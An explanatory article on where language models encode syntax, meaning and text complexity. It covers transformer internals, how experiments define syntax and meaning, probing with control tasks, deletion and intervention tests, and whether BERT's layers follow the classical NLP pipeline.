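# Where language models encode syntax, meaning and text complexity

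## How language models represent text, and how experiments define syntax and meaning

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. To do so, it turns the text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and changes those vectors in a series of steps. Researchers can often use the vectors to predict a sentence's grammar, its meaning and how difficult it is to read. They have more trouble establishing whether this information has a definite place inside the model, partly because they use "syntax" and "meaning" for several different measurements.

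### From text to vectors

All current language models turn text into predictions in much the same way. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, explains the steps for beginners. The model first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most English tokens are whole words, because English makes up so much of the training text. The model splits other languages into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up the token's vector in the token embedding table. The table has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and each row is a vector that might have 768 or 1,024 coordinates in a small model and several thousand in a large one. At this point the vector for *bank* is the same whether the sentence is about rivers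 or loans.

Almost every language model today is a transformer, which adds context to each token's vector through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, carries information from one token's vector to another's. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, show why this is needed with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and a second version that ends in *wide*. The word *it* refers to the chicken in the first version and the road in the second. Each layer has several attention heads. To update a token's vector, a head computes a query vector from that token and a key vector from each token it may draw on. It multiplies the query by every key and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then sums a third set of vectors, the values, in proportion to those weights.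 If the weight on *chicken* is high, the new vector for *it* draws heavily on the vector for *chicken*. The second part of the layer, the feed-forward block, processes each token separately.

Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes something and adds it:

*m* = *x* + attention(*x* and the other tokens it may draw on)

*y* = *m* + feed-forward(*m*)

Here *x* is the vector that enters the layer and *y* is the vector that goes on to the next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this running total as a residual stream, and researchers still use the name. A token's hidden state is the content of the stream at a given layer. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities. What an early layer adds stays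 in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a researcher who finds grammatical information at layer 20 cannot conclude that layer 20 put it there.

A unit is one coordinate of a hidden state, so a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 units. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "neuron" for the numbers that come out of the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward block. In that block, a first matrix expands the hidden state (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer of 2017), the nonlinear function acts on each of the expanded numbers separately, and a second matrix returns the result to the original size.

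The distinction between neurons and units has a mathematical basis. Where all operations are linear, one could rotate the whole vector space and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no single coordinate has a special role. A function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks that symmetry, which makes a neuron more likely than a unit to encode a self-contained property. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026), however, takes its measurements from the residual stream and uses "neurons" for what Ferrando and colleagues would call "units".

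Attention in encoders such as BERT can draw on tokens before and after a word, while attention in decoders such as GPT, Claude and Llama can draw only on earlier ones. The two chicken sentences differ only in a word that comes after *it*, so a decoder's hidden state for *it* is identical in both at every layer. The decoder can't resolve the reference until it processes *tired* or *wide*. Only the last token's vector in a decoder can reflect the whole input, which is why *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) focuses on that position in its study of a model with 32 layers and 4,096 units.

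In its recent V4 models, the Chinese company DeepSeek widened the residual stream into several parallel streams, so each token has several vectors at each layer instead of one. One set of weights combines the streams into a single input for the layer, a second distributes the layer's output across the streams, and a third mixes the streams with one another (DeepSeek, 2026). Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most methods for examining models assume a single stream and cannot be applied directly to models with several.

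They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, erased two streams at a time and then restored one. Streams with similar contents were not always interchangeable. Streams 0 and 2 nearly were. When both were erased, restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the damage to the model's predictions on average, and restoring stream 2 undid 75%. When streams 1 and 3 were erased, restoring stream 3 undid 82%, but restoring stream 1 undid only 67%. In such a model, a token's hidden state consists of one vector per stream, so describing where something is encoded requires specifying the stream as well as the layer.

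### One vector for a whole sentence

A sentence of six tokens has six hidden states at each layer, but a study of sentences usually needs one vector per sentence. The simplest way to get one is to average the hidden states. Averaging can lose word order, however. For example, if an embedding table gave *dogs* the vector (4, 1), *chase* (0, 3) and *cats* (2, 5), then "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" would both average to (2, 3), despite their different meanings. Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that, for older models with one fixed vector per word, an average of word vectors fails to capture how the words combine.

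Averaging a transformer's hidden states preserves some information about word order, because attention has already mixed context into each token's vector. For example, *dogs* after *chase* has a different vector from *dogs* before it. Acevedo and colleagues observed a partial loss of this information in DeepSeek-V3, using a score that compares two sets of sentence vectors. The score is 0 when the two sets have unrelated neighbourhoods and 1 when their nearest neighbours coincide. For sentences with matching grammar, it was above 0.7 at every layer when they concatenated the token vectors, and lower at every layer, though still above 0.4, when they averaged them. For sentences with matching meaning, averaging raised the score, plausibly because paraphrases put the same content in a different order.

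Concatenating the token vectors, or laying them end to end, preserves their order but produces a much longer vector, so six vectors of 4,096 units become one of 24,576. It also requires the same number of tokens from every sentence, so Acevedo and colleagues used the last six for syntax and the last three for meaning. Many researchers instead use only the hidden state of the last token, which in a decoder can draw on all the tokens before it. That vector may still summarize the sentence poorly, because training shapes it to predict the next word. When Acevedo and colleagues informally tried using the last token alone, they found similar patterns but a weaker signal. A finding that sentence vectors hold little syntax may therefore be due more to averaging the token vectors than to the model.

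### Syntax and meaning in linguistics

Syntax is the structure by which words combine into phrases and sentences. In "She announced this in January", *she* is the subject of *announced* and *this* is its direct object. Semantics concerns meaning, or what a sentence conveys about the world. The two can vary partly independently. In an example from Acevedo and colleagues, "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care" have nearly the same meaning but different syntax. "We can barely see the stars" has the same syntax as the first sentence but an unrelated meaning.

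Linguists have long disagreed about how separate syntax is from meaning. Noam Chomsky and the generative tradition hold that syntax is autonomous, with rules that refer to categories such as noun phrase and verb phrase and work without reference to meaning. Chomsky's best-known example is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but nonsensical. Functionalists such as William Croft and Adele Goldberg regard grammar and meaning as strongly entangled. Goldberg argues that a sentence pattern has a meaning of its own. *Sneeze* does not normally take an object, but in "She sneezed the napkin off the table" readers understand from the pattern that she made the napkin move. Language models offer a new kind of evidence. If syntax and meaning proved separable in a model trained only on raw text, that would be some evidence for autonomy, while a thorough mixture would favour the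 functionalists. Both conclusions depend on whether the experiment has correctly measured syntax and meaning.

### Stand-ins for meaning

Experimenters cannot directly match thousands of sentences for "meaning" or "syntax", so they use a proxy, a property that a fixed procedure can hold constant or vary. Every proxy fails to track meaning or syntax in some cases.

The two sentences about rules show the limits of using paraphrase to define meaning, though it is the obvious choice. The second sentence leaves out *we*, so a reader no longer learns who has to follow the rules. It also repeats *the*, *rules* and *must* from the first, so the two vectors might be similar only because the sentences share words. Acevedo and colleagues kept only pairs with a word overlap below 0.65, which is a fairly lenient limit. Overlap is also a poor guide to meaning, since "Dogs chase cats" and "Cats chase dogs"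 share every word even though they mean different things.

Translation removes most of the shared vocabulary but not always the shared syntax. The Spanish version of the first rules sentence, "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas", keeps the English order of verb and object, so a similarity between the English and Spanish vectors could be partly grammatical. The Turkish version, "Kurallara dikkatle uymalıyız", starts with the word for "rules" and ends with the verb. Acevedo and colleagues averaged over six languages, including Turkish, Arabic and Chinese, which should dilute the effect of any one language's grammar. Language models produced the translations, and speakers of each language checked a random sample of at least 50.

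Measures of word similarity rely on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a learner could work out what *difficult* means from having met *hard* next to the same words, such as *decision* and *steep hill*. The distance between two word vectors is therefore used to measure how much the words differ in meaning. But opposites can share contexts too, as *easy* and *hard* do with *decision*. Millière notes that latent semantic analysis, a vector method from the late 1980s, picked up antonyms as well as synonyms, so closeness in such a space shows that two words are related but not how. A measure on single words also can't capture relations within a sentence, such as who is chasing whom.

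### Stand-ins for syntax

For syntax, Acevedo and colleagues matched sentences by their sequence of parts of speech, or template. They acknowledge that sentences with the same template can differ in structure. "I ate the mango with a spoon" runs pronoun, verb, determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun, and so does "I liked the twist in the plot". But *with a spoon* modifies *ate*, while *in the plot* modifies *twist*. They checked samples from all their templates and found that each tended to go with a single structure. They argue that their design only needs different templates to pick out different structures. Even that is doubtful in minor cases. Their tag set distinguishes singular from plural nouns, so "The fox hid" and "The foxes hid" have different templates, though most syntacticians would draw the same tree for both.

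Distance in a parse tree handles the mango example better. In such a tree, each word is linked to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. Under a common scheme, *spoon* is one link from *ate* and two from *mango*, while *plot* is one link from *twist* and two from *liked*. This measure also has a limitation, because it ignores the type of each link. In "Dogs chase cats", both nouns are one link from the verb and two from each other. These distances are the same in "Cats chase dogs", even though the subject and object have swapped.

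A third approach contrasts grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is grammatical, but replacing *are* with *is* makes it ungrammatical. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, the singular *cabinet*, would wrongly choose *is*. Researchers often use such minimal pairs to search for individual units that respond to syntax. However, each pair tests only one rule, and number agreement is also tied to meaning, since *keys* is plural because there are several keys. A unit whose value changes with the number of the subject might track a grammatical category or just the idea of more than one thing.

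Surface form is the loosest stand-in for syntax. Some analyses compare "2 + 2" with "two plus two", or a message with and without emoji, and call the difference syntactic, though a linguist would not. Both arithmetic expressions join two numbers with the same operator and are the same words when read aloud, but they differ in notation. Because they share no tokens, their vectors already differ in the token embedding table, before the first layer. A part of the model that responds to only one of them may be responding to digits and a plus sign.

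These four measures give different results for the same pair of sentences. The sentences about the mango and the plot have the same syntax when measured by part-of-speech sequence but different syntax when measured by tree distance. A grammaticality test does not distinguish them because both are correct, and a comparison of notation does not because both use ordinary spelling. So if one study finds syntax in the first few layers of a model and another finds it in the middle layers, the results need not conflict, because the first study may have located information about word classes and the second information about which phrase attaches to which.

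## What it means for a model to store linguistic information

Researchers who agree on how to measure syntax can still disagree about what it means for a model to store it. They may be making any of four claims:

1. The property is decodable, so a probe (a small model trained on the larger model's frozen vectors) can predict it.
2. The property is linearly decodable, so a probe can predict it from nothing more than a weighted sum of the units.
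3. The property is concentrated, so a few units or directions carry most of the information.
4. The model uses the property, so changing the information inside the model changes the output.

Each claim can hold without the next. Suppose that two units are each either +1 or −1, and that a sentence is a question exactly when they have the same sign. Whether the sentence is a question can be decoded perfectly from the two units, but no weighted sum of them separates the questions, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), from the other sentences, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). A small neural network can separate them because it can compute intermediate values.

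A property can also be linearly decodable without being concentrated in a few units. Suppose a plural subject raises each of 4,096 units by 0.05 standard deviations, and the units vary independently. A probe that adds up all the units will tell singular from plural subjects correctly about 95% of the time, but a probe on any ten of them will be right only about 53% of the time. The information lies along one direction but is spread across all the units, so anyone who claims that it is concentrated has to specify whether they mean in one direction or in a few units.

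Some information is stored in a vector's overall length (its norm) rather than in any particular unit. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) replaced every coordinate of a sentence embedding with random values but kept the vector's length. The score of a probe for the number of words in the sentence fell from 0.948 to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.5 only when they randomized the vector's length too. The remaining signal is small, but a search through individual units would miss it.

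Finally, a model can hold concentrated information that it doesn't use. One unit might track sentence length perfectly while every later layer multiplies that unit's value by zero. A model can also use information that no linear probe can find. A later feed-forward block could use the question property, for example, because the block is nonlinear.

### How probing works

Probing predates the current generation of models. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) assembled ten tasks that later researchers have often reused. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a collection of books and labelled them, using a parser for the grammatical labels. They then used an encoder with frozen weights to turn each sentence into a single vector. Finally, they trained a probe to predict the labels from the vectors of 100,000 sentences and tested it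 on 10,000 others.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one of their encoders, a recurrent network (an older design that processes words in sequence) trained to translate English into French. It also gives scores for the same network with random weights and for a plain average of word vectors.

| What the probe predicts | Commonest label | Average of word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
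|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six bands | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Whether two adjacent words are in the wrong order | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
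| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| Whether one noun or verb is a random replacement | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Whether two joined clauses are in reverse order | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

A probe predicts tense with 89.5% accuracy from the trained encoder, but it does almost as well from the average of word vectors or from the untrained encoder. The score is therefore weak evidence that the encoder learned about tense from translation. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can often get the tense right without identifying the main verb. Training made more difference to the results for top-level phrases and the number of the object, and it made individual words much harder to recover.

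A baseline of surface words measures how well a probe can do without context, while an untrained model measures how much of the score comes from the network's design and any pre-trained word vectors it starts from. On the task with a replaced noun or verb, a probe on the word vectors scores close to chance, but the untrained network matches the trained one, so training does not explain the score.

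The labels for these tasks also need care, because researchers classify the same task differently. Conneau and colleagues classified tense and number under semantics, but called the boundary with syntax "somewhat arbitrary". Klubička and Kelleher classified both under morphology, the study of word forms, and moved the clause-order task from semantics to syntax.

### When the probe learns the task itself

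A probe is a trained model, so a high score might come from the probe's own learning. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a part-of-speech probe could memorize that the vector for *walk* goes with the tag "verb". This would work even if the vector only identified the word and contained nothing about its role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so if *dog* drew "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. Since no rule of grammar predicts these tags, the probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They then defined

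selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two probes each tag 1,000 test words:

| Probe | Correct on real tags | Correct on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 940 (94%) | 600 (60%) | 34 points |
| Small neural network | 960 (96%) | 920 (92%) | 4 points |

The linear probe is two points less accurate than the network probe but gives much better evidence about the vectors. The network does nearly as well on nonsense, so memorized vocabulary could account for most of its score.

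Hewitt and Liang's actual results, from probing the recurrent language model ELMo, were even more lopsided. The linear probe and the network were almost equally accurate on real tags, at 97.2% and 97.3%, but the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 and the network's was 4.5. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 elements to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

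Judging a probe by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, so memorization helps the probe more there.

However, linear probes are not always the right choice. When the task was to find which word each word depends on, a neural network probe reached 92.3% accuracy, while a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function cannot access some information about syntactic trees. The network's higher accuracy is weak evidence for this by itself, because it also scored 93.0% on the control task, but they found that some networks less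 prone to memorizing still beat the bilinear probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are artificially simple and reward pure memorization, because they give each word a single fixed tag, while real words can change category, as *love* does between noun and verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests ranked it the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the number of bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, which penalizes complicated probes.

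Researchers still use control tasks, but they now design them around the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task directly. Earlier states tend to work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. As a control, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B outperformed this control.

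### Information that a limited reader can use

Probes can't easily be replaced by calculating how much information about grammar each layer contains, because the standard mathematical definition of information is not much help here. A model computes its vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the grammar than the sentence itself does. By the same definition, an encrypted message is as informative as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

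*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) fixes this by limiting the reader. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, applied the idea to language models. Let *V* be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The information about a property *Y* that this family can use in a vector *R* is

*I*<sub>V</sub>(*R* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *R*)

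*H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) is the lowest average uncertainty about *Y*, in bits, that any probe in the family can achieve without the vector, and *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *R*) is the lowest with it. In the earlier example of two units with matching or opposite signs, suppose all four combinations are equally common. A small network has one bit of uncertainty without the vector and none with it, so it can use one bit. A linear probe can use zero bits. The vector is the same in both cases, so anyone making a claim about what a layer encodes has to specify the kind of probe.

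This definition also explains what a layer can add. The layer can rearrange the information it receives about the sentence so that a simple probe can extract it, even though it can't create new information about the sentence.

Hewitt and colleagues used this framework to improve on the usual baseline. In their method, conditional probing, one probe gets the word vector and the hidden state together, another gets only the word vector, and the difference between their scores is what the hidden state contributes. The usual baseline instead compares a probe on the layer alone with a probe on plain word vectors, which can hide that contribution. Suppose a layer captured only the parts of speech that the word alone leaves open, such as whether *love* is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. Most words are not ambiguous in this way, so the probe on that layer would score worse than the probe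 on word vectors, and subtracting one score from the other would wrongly suggest that the layer contains nothing useful.

In RoBERTa, a 12-layer encoder similar to BERT, the usual comparison suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the word vectors fades, while the information that comes from context persists into deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same pattern.

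### Testing whether the model uses the information

No refinement of the probe can show that the model uses what the probe finds. In experiments described in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes for tense and number did about equally well whether or not the model's training task required the property. A test for use has to intervene on the model. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe the quantity that such tests measure, the indirect effect:

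indirect effect = output with *z* at its normal value − output with *z* set to another value

Here *z* can be a neuron, a direction, a subspace or a whole layer, and the input stays the same.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this to grammar in BERT. They trained a linear probe on the final hidden states, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did meaningfully better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer, which was about 94% accurate before the deletions. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

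| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
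| Ends of phrases | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases with over 83% accuracy, and that information was easy to delete, but deleting it did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and the probe scores are not strictly comparable, since guessing alone gets 86% on named entities. The phrase boundaries still clearly show that a probe can decode information that has no measurable use in this test.

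That result depends on the task. BERT's accuracy was so high to begin with because it could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%, and deleting the starts and ends of phrases lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random deletion. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to work from context. The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal to define representation partly by whether information is used for a particular task, and objects that the resulting claims would be less general.

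The effects of deleting information about coarse parts of speech were easier to interpret. With the word hidden, accuracy on determiners such as *the* fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences the model replaced *and* with *rotate* and *of* with *say*.

### Damage to other information

The number of directions deleted could also explain the large losses in the table. BERT's hidden states have 768 units, so deleting 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind. Random deletion was included as a control for this, and for grammatical relations it caused nearly as large a loss as targeted deletion.

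In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. Random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for grammatical relations and fine parts of speech, so the original method gave no evidence that the model used either. They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, found by comparing the average vector for that label with the average for all the others. LEACE is proven to remove all linear information about the property.

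| Property | Mean projection | Random, same number | LEACE | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

Both methods passed the random-deletion test for all three properties, so the conclusion that BERT uses them still holds, but the effect is much smaller than the older method indicated. Removing grammatical relations lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, not 87. The information also appears to be concentrated in fewer directions. Removing 41 was enough to bring a probe for grammatical relations close to guessing, while the older method had to remove more than 700.

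Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the altered model, which should repair the damage if only the target information is missing. With grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to 96.8% after mean projection but only to 87.1% after the original method, so the original method must have destroyed something else. They could not obtain the data to retest phrase boundaries. But deleting too much would tend to exaggerate how much a model uses the information, so it is unlikely to explain a finding that the model doesn't use it. A more plausible explanation is that the method missed a nonlinear trace of the information.

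Altering a property may be a better test than removing it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, gave BERT sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door" and tried to change the encoded subject from singular to plural, which should change the verb from *locks* to *lock*. They used separate probes to check whether each intervention changed the encoded number of the subject and preserved that of the nearby noun. In the last layer, the deletion method from the original amnesic experiments scored 0.33 out of 1 for changing its target. A method that used the same classifiers to switch singular to plural scored 1.00, and it was only slightly worse at preserving the other noun's number (0.72 against 0.78).

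Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion works poorly because every English noun has grammatical number, so the altered vector corresponds to no possible sentence. They also found that nonlinear interventions were more reliable in layers 1 to 9 and linear ones in layers 10 to 12. A linear test may therefore miss information in a model's middle layers.

Even when a model uses a probe's direction, it may not use everything that contributes to it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They broke the model's hidden states into sparse features, which are elements of a learned dictionary, and ranked them twice, by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's true-or-false answer. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common. Removing shared features flipped 13% to 27% of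 the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

### Requirements for a claim of location

A claim that a layer makes some property decodable needs only a well-controlled probe. To claim that a model stores a property in a particular place and uses it there, researchers have to show more:

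1. They state how they measured the property and exactly where they looked: the layer, the neurons, units or directions, and the way they combined token vectors.
2. They state what kind of probe they used, because linear and nonlinear probes can give different answers.
3. The probe beats both a surface-word baseline and an untrained model, and probes of the same kind do much worse on a suitable control task.
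4. A probe limited to the proposed place does nearly as well as one with the whole vector, and much better than one limited to a random place of the same size. A new probe on everything outside that place does badly; otherwise, the model has other copies.
5. Removing or altering the information there changes the relevant output more than a random change of the same size, and leaves other information largely intact.
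6. The result holds for texts of a different kind from those that the researchers used to find the place.

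## Which layers carry syntax and which carry meaning

Before neural networks became standard, text-analysis software usually worked as a pipeline. It labelled each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, parsed the sentence, marked the names of people and places, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally decided which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). The best-known claim about where language models encode linguistic information is that their layers follow the same order, from parts of speech to sentence structure to meaning.

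### The pipeline claim in BERT

The claim comes from early research on BERT. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, froze the model and trained probes on eight labelling tasks. Each probe received a weighted sum of all the layers and learned the weights along with the task. The weights *s*<sub>0</sub> to *s*<sub>L</sub> add up to 1, and layer 0 is the token embedding table. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

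centre of gravity = 0 × *s*<sub>0</sub> + 1 × *s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *L* × *s*<sub>L</sub>

Here is an example with invented weights for a four-layer model:

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| Dependencies | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Semantic relations | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
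| Coreference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.8 |

Dependencies and semantic relations have the same centre of gravity, but the probe for dependencies puts most of its weight on layer 2, while the probe for semantic relations weights every layer equally. Tenney and colleagues therefore also reported how far each set of weights was from uniform. The weights are also comparable only if the layers' vectors have similar lengths. A layer whose vectors are ten times as long as another's can contribute as much to the sum with a tenth of the weight.

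Their second measure, the expected layer, uses scores instead of weights. They trained one probe on layer 0, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. If the scores were 70, 80, 86, 88 and 90, the gains would be 10, 6, 2 and 2, and the expected layer would be (1 × 10 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 2) / 20 = 1.8.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures placed parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But the measures differed on depth, with the largest gains mostly in layers 1 to 7 and the weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow cues let the probes classify many examples correctly at early layers. They also found that syntactic tasks relied on a few layers, while semantic tasks tended to draw on the whole network rather than mainly on the top layers.

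Individual sentences did not always follow the pipeline's order, in which names are classified before semantic roles. A poster by Tenney and colleagues gives the example "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where *Toronto* is a sports team. By layer 2 or 3, the probes for the 12-layer BERT had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", but their label for the name changed from a place to an organization only over layers 3 to 7.

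Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, gave a simplified account in which the bottom layers encode surface features, the middle layers syntax and the top layers semantics. They tested each layer of the 12-layer BERT on the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column shows where the trained model had its largest lead over an untrained one.

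| What the probe predicts | Their category | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 | Largest lead over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 | Layer 3 |
| Which word the sentence contains | Surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 | Layer 4 |
| Depth of the parse tree | Syntax | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 | Layer 6 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntax | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 | Layers 9 and 10 |
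| Two adjacent words in the wrong order | Syntax | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 | Layer 9 |
| Tense of the main verb | Semantics | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 | Layer 9 |
| Number of the subject | Semantics | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 | Layer 9 |
| Number of the object | Semantics | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 | Layer 1 |
| A randomly replaced noun or verb | Semantics | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 | Layer 12 |
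| Two joined clauses in reverse order | Semantics | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 | Layer 9 |

The surface tasks fit the slogan well, but the syntactic and semantic tasks do not separate as it predicts. Detecting swapped words, a syntactic task, peaks at layer 9, later than the semantic tasks of identifying the number of the subject or the object. Only one of the five semantic tasks peaks at the top. The best layer also depends on the baseline. For the number of the object, it is layer 7 by raw accuracy but layer 1 by the lead over an untrained model.

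### How much of the pipeline survives

Jawahar and colleagues also found a reason some properties peak later than others. They tested how well each layer could predict whether a verb was singular or plural. When no noun of the opposite number stood between the verb and its subject, accuracy rose only from 90.9% at layer 1 to 95.7% at layer 8. When one did, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", accuracy rose from 40.4% to 75.7%. The grammatical rule is the same in both cases, but the harder sentences depended much more on the later layers.

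Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, showed that differences in context length, the distance between the first and last words that a label concerns, can change the apparent order of tasks in the pipeline. They reproduced the 2019 results and then grouped the examples by context length. Suppose names have an expected layer of 3 when the context is short and 6 when it is long, while dependencies have expected layers of 2 and 5. Dependencies come earlier at both lengths. But if most names in the test data have short contexts and most dependencies have long ones, the averages will be close to 3 for names and 5 for dependencies, and dependencies will seem to come later.

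The numbers in that example are invented, but Slobodkin and colleagues found the same reversal in BERT. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than names in every range of context lengths, but a higher one when all the names spanned 3 to 5 words and all the dependencies spanned 9 or more. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different orderings of seven tasks, though not every ordering was possible because some pairs of tasks barely overlapped. The order found in any one dataset therefore depends as much on its sentences as on BERT.

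In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined both 2019 studies and concluded that the evidence for separate surface, syntactic and semantic layers was inconclusive. They objected to treating depth alone as the explanation, because a token's position in the sentence also matters. They did not find BERT's layers to be linguistically arbitrary.

Surface information is easiest to decode in the early layers, and properties that depend on distant words tend to become decodable later than properties of a single word. Syntax often involves neighbouring words and coreference often doesn't, so on average the layers resemble a pipeline from syntax to meaning, though the two don't have separate stages.

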